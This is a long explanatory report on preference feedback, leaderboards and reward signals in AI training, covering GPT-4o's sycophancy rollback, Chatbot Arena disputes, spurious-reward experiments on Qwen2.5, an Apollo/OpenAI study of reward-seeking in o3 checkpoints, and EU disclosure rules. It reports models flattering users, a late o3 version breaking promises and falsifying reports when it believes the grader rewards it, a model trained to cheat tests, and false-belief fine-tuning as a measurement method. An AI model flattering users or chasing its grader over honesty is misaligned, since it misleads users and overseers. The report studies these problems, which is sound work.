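OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.) By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

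OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the second, from 2 May, it said it trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal was or whether people's comparisons of responses contributed to it.

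### How a new signal can outweigh an old one

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about her plan to quit her job and put her savings into a business selling hand-painted phone cases. One possible response points out that her figures leave nothing for rent, while another calls the plan brave and tells her to resign. OpenAI has not published the formula or weights it uses to combine scores, so the example below uses invented scores and a simple weighted average.

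| | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 80% and 20% | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.60 | **0.70** |

The primary signal scores the candid response higher by the same margin in both cases. But once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight, the flattering response gets the higher total, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more likely. A moderate change of weight can therefore reverse the effect of training on every prompt where the two signals rank the responses differently.

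A thumbs-down is useful because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. But people click soon after reading, and the user with the phone cases will not find out for months that the advice was bad. This problem differs from the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw with R1's learned preference reward, because the thumbs signal could reward flattery even if it predicted users' clicks perfectly.

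How much the thumbs data contributed to the model's flattery is less certain than many summaries suggest. In its first post, OpenAI presented short-term feedback as the cause, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, repeats that account. In its second post, OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

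### The tests that missed the problem

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

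Only the expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model at length, raised a concern. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied on much the same judgments as the new reward, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on it. The experts instead judged the model against OpenAI's intentions for it, and nobody had trained the model specifically to please them.

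OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback.

OpenAI has since reported, in the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, that its sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard chat model. GPT-5's reasoning model scored lower still. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In an addendum that October, OpenAI added tests of related risks, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It consulted more than 170 mental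 health experts for that work.

These results let readers follow the symptom, but they leave open whether OpenAI still uses thumbs data as a reward, and with what weight.

Users in April 2025 had even less information. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes lacked detail. Someone who noticed on Saturday that ChatGPT had started praising everything could not tell whether the cause was the system prompt, the memory feature, new data or a new reward. OpenAI had changed the system prompt by Monday and the model by Tuesday. Even with open weights, researchers could have measured the change but not explained it.

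### How anonymous votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site opened in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

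The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. Here each model has one score, R, instead of a separate score for each response:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. The formula also applies to pairs of models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

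Voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses. The default ranking has therefore adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold text since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described an experiment that turned some ordinary conversations on the site into votes. People in these conversations leaned towards the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier responses. The operators now correct for both biases.

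### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

The operators of Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena and now Arena, published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Maverick. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's responses were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version to the ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put that version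 in 32nd place.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. But Meta's announcement did not explain how the two versions differed. It described Maverick's post-training as light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on hard prompts, then light direct preference optimization. A reader could easily have taken the score of 1417 as evidence that this recipe worked, when much of it probably came from tuning that the downloadable model lacked.

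### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies, and others were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They analysed two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this incorrectly, so the method can misattribute them.

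A developer could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's score. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but a developer who picks the highest score still benefits from it. If the typical error is 10 points, the highest of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. In a second test, the researchers submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

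The study also found unequal access to the site's data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to them, but developers whose models run elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

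The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model is good at Russian but the site stopped showing it early, its score would still be based mostly on English prompts.

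### The operators' reply

In its reply, Arena rejected several of these claims. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had room. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January 2025, including those that handle images. The operators also said they showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. They promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

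The operators and Singh and colleagues disagree less than it seems about open models' share of the site's activity. The operators said it was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' estimates brings it to 38.6%.

The dispute about how much private testing raises scores is more important. Singh and colleagues' simulations are weak evidence of the size of the gain. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Chatbot Arena's operators objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

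The operators are right that more votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove real differences between variants. If a company picks the one of its 27 variants whose length and emoticons appeal most to voters, later voters will probably like them too. The operators saw no problem with that, writing that if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. Whether they are right depends on how well a vote on a single conversation measures what people need from a model, and the GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt that it measures this well.

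### What models learn from votes

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Chatbot Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures that differed only in the share of that data. GPT-4o compared each copy's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

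| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Repeated prompts may explain part of the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Chatbot Arena's operators fairly objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a model as the judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

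Huang and colleagues ran an experiment in October 2026 in which ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people voted on the assistants in blind comparisons. Each agent then received the votes from its own assistant's comparisons (213 to 276 per agent) and had three more days to improve the assistant. People then voted on the new versions. NVIDIA's own assistant took part unchanged in both rounds, which made the rounds comparable.

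After an adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants improved relative to NVIDIA's. The median gain was 28 points. Performance on other tests barely changed, and the assistants whose ratings rose most were not the ones that improved most on those tests. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents could also use other data in the extra three days. The ratings also rest on fewer than 2,000 votes in total.

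Individual assistants won votes in different ways. The one that improved most went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, while its median response grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain was probably deserved, because 61 tokens is too short for many questions. Another assistant gained 98 points with responses of almost the same length as before. A third gained 68 points while becoming less safe. Its score for helping with harmful requests, where higher is worse, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, and readers could not have learned this from its rating.

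### What the ranking still does not reveal

The operators have changed several of their rules since 2025. That July, they began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. In September, they began labeling scores "preliminary" for models first tested in private, until enough people have voted on the released version. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

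| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants | Arena gives scores of unreleased models only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | developers may test several, with no stated number |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | no such rule |
| Choose fairly which models to show | usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
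| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

To get a score at launch from private testing, a developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses the case of Llama 4, where the tested and released models differed.

Arena still gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. A model may score highly because it is better at many tasks, because it was the luckiest or most appealing of many variants, or because it was trained on conversations from the site. The score alone does not show which explanation applies. A reader would also need to know how many variants the developer tested and whether it trained on the site's data.

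The same uncertainty applies to the high Chatbot Arena rankings of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, but outsiders can download those models and test them on tasks that no Arena voter has seen.

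## Qwen2.5: reward experiments on a model with undisclosed data

In 2025, many researchers studied reinforcement learning for reasoning by downloading a model and training it further with rewards they chose. They often started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba had released the weights and named some of its data sources, but it had not released the data. Some Qwen2.5 models improved under almost any reward, even a random one. Researchers still disagree about why, because they can't check what data the models had already been trained on.

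### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of Washington, tested how good a reward has to be to improve a model. They used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. They varied the rule that decides whether an answer earns 1 or 0, then measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

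| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss says so | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong, then rewarded it for repeating that wrong answer. Rewarding answers by coin toss gave the model no information, yet it produced a gain nearly three quarters as large as rewarding correct answers did.

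Unlike Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse under random and wrong-answer rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward.

Shao and colleagues cite ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen models. The team retested two published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both methods worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on others. A researcher who had tried a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could easily have mistaken a useless reward for a good one.

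### How truncated questions exposed memorised problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test questions. They cut off each question partway through and asked the model to continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

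The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama scored 1%.

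This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. If Qwen were just good at guessing how math problems end, it should have completed some of the 2025 questions too. But not every older test had leaked, since Qwen completed only 0.4% of the questions in Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

Wu and colleagues then built a test that could not have leaked. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, with anywhere from 1 to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals, which a model seldom gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

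reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid division by zero. If the right answer is 10 and the model gives 10.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random and wrong-answer rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward so that worse answers earned more made performance collapse.

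### Leaked answers or existing habits

Rewarding answers by coin toss still changes the model, even though right and wrong answers are rewarded equally often. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to GRPO's clip function, which limits how far each batch of updates can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the starting probability, as in an example from Wu and colleagues, a token that starts at 0.5 can drift between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, only updates that lower the probability count, and below 0.4, only updates that raise it, so the token gets pushed back from both sides. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect, and it pushes the probability up. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

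Both papers accept this mechanism but disagree about what Qwen was already likely to write. Wu and colleagues think it was mostly memorised answers. Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted its output without being able to run it. Of these answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without code. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards.

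Three observations support the explanation that the gains came from the model's habit of using Python. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Rewarding the right format no longer helped once the researchers withheld the reward from answers containing Python. And the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers could not explain. But rewarding wrong answers still improved results on MATH-500 without Python, so the habit can't fully explain the gains.

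Apart from the truncated questions, the best evidence for contamination is Shao and colleagues' own AIME results. On the 2024 contest, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On the 2025 contest, which took place after Alibaba had trained the model, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A general habit of writing code should have helped in both years. However, each contest has only 30 questions, and the researchers call their AIME results noisy.

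The results on generated arithmetic fit contamination well, but they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. Besides using new problems, the arithmetic experiment differs from the MATH-500 one in its training problems and in giving partial credit under the correct reward. The results also don't rule out that the model has a habit that only helps with ordinary math problems. Writing code, for example, may be little help in computing long decimals if nothing runs the code.

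A starting score that was too low may also explain part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to that level. Shao and colleagues themselves report that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones, and *Spurious Rewards* is the first paper on their list.

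The two main explanations may also share a cause. Wu and colleagues found that some of Qwen's answers to truncated questions contained valid Python, and they suspect that the training data included test problems with worked solutions. If many of those solutions were in Python, Qwen could have learned both the answers and the habit of writing Python from the same data.

Alibaba could settle much of this by searching its training data to see which MATH-500 problems were there, whether they came with solutions, and how many of the solutions used code. If the test problems were absent, the contamination account would be much less plausible. If they were present, finding out how much of the random-reward gain depended on them would still require removing them, retraining the model and repeating the experiment. That would be expensive, but anyone with the data and enough computing power could do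 it.

### What later studies add

Without the data, researchers have kept looking for indirect evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, from December 2025, disputes the clipping account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the debate, the paper argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. It proposes instead that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. The paper also notes that Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. The researchers believe the model had not seen their own training problems, but their only evidence is that the datasets don't appear on Alibaba's list of sources.

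In January 2026, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favoured memorisation as the explanation for the gains. A month later, Shao and colleagues revised *Spurious Rewards*. The first version left the mechanism to future work, but the new abstract gives clipping as the explanation and says that large gains on Qwen can occur without "genuine capability improvements". The paper's ICML conference page recommends random rewards as a routine control. Ai2 had already used them to check whether test questions had leaked into Olmo 3's training data.

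The most informative follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training data. It applied reinforcement learning on freshly generated arithmetic word problems to each of several checkpoints from different points in the model's training. At the end of ordinary pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The model then entered mid-training, a late phase that uses selected, more task-focused text. After just 5 billion tokens of it, the model solved 13.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

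The problems were new, so memorised answers cannot explain that gain. The researchers also trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random scores. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference therefore comes partly from the network itself, not only from the quality of the answers that happen to earn a reward. This favours some version of the habit explanation, at least for OLMo 2.

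But the effect varies widely between runs and between checkpoints. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average produced most of the gain. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit on the finished OLMo 2, and it is a reason to distrust any claim about random rewards that rests on a single run.

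Mao and colleagues could not have done this with Qwen2.5, because Alibaba released no checkpoints from partway through pre-training. With OLMo 2, anyone who wants to know what changed in those 5 billion tokens can read them.

Another way around the problem is to train a model from scratch on known data, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They argue that undisclosed pre-training data are a main reason studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. They trained models on generated problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning. On problems in that range, the models became more reliable but solved none that they couldn't already solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that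 range, did enable them to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

The researchers also varied how often a particular kind of story appeared in pre-training. When it made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to those stories, but 1% was enough. Nobody can measure such a threshold in Qwen2.5 without knowing its pre-training data. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to Qwen2.5, because the models in this study were trained only on arithmetic stories and have 100 million parameters, about one-seventieth as many as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

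According to *Checking the Checkers*, the question about Qwen remains open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The survey does find agreement that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Inside access: four versions of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) drew on access that the Qwen researchers lacked. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of the four is the o3 released to the public.

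The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what people want or what it believes its grader rewards. These look the same for as long as the grader rewards what people want. To pull them apart, the team gave the model false beliefs:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, from an imaginary world. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. In a second set, the preferences are swapped.
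2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of o3 on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the users like. They never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. Both copies solve the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions.

A model that follows the grader will write more comprehensions in the first case than in the second, and one that follows users will do the opposite. Simply stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, since the model might not believe them or might recognise a test. The score is

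gap = logit(rate in copy 1) − logit(rate in copy 2), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive to changes in rates close to 0% or 100%.

The team repeated this for three choices of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version of o3, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew from the early to the late versions in every pairing that included the grader, and changed much less in the others. If later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, the other gaps, such as the one between users and leadership, should have grown too.

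The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks and loops are harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with the gap calculated from the two rates.

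| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, though the columns were meant to differ only in what the model believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

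Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 result comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The result is good evidence that sensitivity to the grader grew during this run, but weaker evidence about other runs or about models that have also had safety training.

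Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because they would need the saved versions of o3 and a way to fine-tune them. OpenAI has released neither the early nor the late version, and its own researcher on the project did most of the training. Anyone using o3 through OpenAI's products would see only the finished model, after safety training had been added.

The method works on open-weight models. The team applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and to a copy that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat on the tests. When the grader and another authority disagreed about comprehensions, the average difference between the two sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Outsiders could try Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think for a comparison within one run. But a null result would be hard to interpret, because the team had to adjust its documents and training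 extensively before the method gave reliable results.

### What varied training may favour

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

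An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates. If they are split evenly over 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 updates, which may be enough for the model to learn a separate trick for each. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help on every kind of task, so up to 10,000 updates can reinforce it in either case.

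*Physics of RL* works through a toy model with the same tendency. Reasoning about reward can start out rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the state of a model before reinforcement learning shapes which patterns grow. Qwen's Python habit under random rewards looks like an example of this.

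The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it. The later versions had more training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. To test the prediction properly, researchers would train several copies of one starting model with the same amount of computing power, each on a different number of task types, and measure how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards. They would need the starting checkpoint, the training tasks, the code that scores them, and a record of how often the model already reasoned about graders before this training. Developers can collect all of this for their own models. Outsiders could attempt a small version with Olmo 3, but its reinforcement learning prompts fall into only four broad groups, which may be too little variety for the effect to show.

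## Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

No law required Alibaba to describe Qwen2.5's training data when it released the model in 2024. For newer models, the EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training data since August 2025, and California has required a similar statement since January 2026. Both laws cover post-training, but they deal mostly with where data came from and don't directly require developers to explain how people's choices between responses shaped the reward.

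### What the EU template asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, even if they release the weights openly. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

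Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data. If Alibaba publishes one for Qwen2.5, it probably won't show whether test questions leaked into the training data. Developers have to name a public dataset in the template only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a few thousand math problems would fall far below that threshold.

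The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The template's most detailed questions are therefore about web data. Developers have to name their crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. For the total amount of text, they only pick one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to give the mix of sources.

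The Commission says the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Preference data could come under several headings, depending on who made the judgments. The table shows the most likely headings.

| Source of the judgments | Section of the template | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators working for the developer | 2.6, other sources | a description in prose |
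| A private dataset from another company | 2.2, private data | the type of data and, if unlicensed, a general description |
| Users' ratings | 2.4, user data | which products the data came from |
| Another model | 2.5, synthetic data | the model's name, or some information if it is not on the market |
| A public dataset such as HelpSteer3 | 2.1, public data | its name if it is large, otherwise a general description |

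The template gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example of synthetic data, but the answers can be very short. If DeepSeek filled in the template for R1, it would have to name DeepSeek-V3, which made the helpfulness comparisons, but it could leave out the number of pairs, the instructions V3 followed, and how briefly DeepSeek used the preference reward.

The template has two other gaps that matter for preference data. Its section on synthetic data excludes models that only "clean or enrich" data, so a developer need not mention a model used to select which human judgments to keep. It also has no question about rewards. It covers math problems used in reinforcement learning because they are training content, but not the program that checks the answers. The Commission deliberately left out such details to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and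 train their models".

Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and the number of data points. This is much closer to what a researcher would want to know about a reward, but the documentation is not public. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risks.

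### Google's summary and a fuller one

Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market and a month before the AI Office could enforce the rules. It repeats the model card's sentence on post-training data and adds little detail. Google writes that its private datasets from other companies cover subjects including "educational materials, scientific reasoning, and mathematics". These may be the multi-step reasoning data that the model card mentions, but the phrase could equally describe textbooks or olympiad problems with every step graded.

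Comparisons made by people working for Google would belong under "other sources". Google's entry there refers to datasets that it acquires or generates in its business, "or directly from its workforce", but does not mention labels or comparisons. Raters may be part of that workforce, or they may work for a contractor.

Google's answer on synthetic data is confusing. Google says it used the publicly available Gemini 3 family to generate this data, but the summary covers that same family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The later models could have learned from Gemini 3 Pro's outputs, but Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have learned from models built on it. The summary also does not make clear which model, if any, supplied rewards for Gemini 3's training. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is clearer about synthetic data because it names three earlier GPT models as sources.

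The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field of the public summary of training content for Apertus, its family of open models, and marked those that did not apply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, gave the summary the highest scores of the five they assessed, 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. They recommend it as an example for other developers. Apertus was easier to document than Gemini because its developer has no products that collect user data.

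### How researchers in Dublin graded the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla turned the template into 242 questions. A sufficient answer earns 1 point, a partly sufficient one 0.5 and an insufficient one 0, and important questions count for more. For example, a developer might earn the full point for naming the model that generated its synthetic data, half a point for writing that it "may use internal models", and nothing for leaving the field blank. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score covers how easy the summary is to find and understand.

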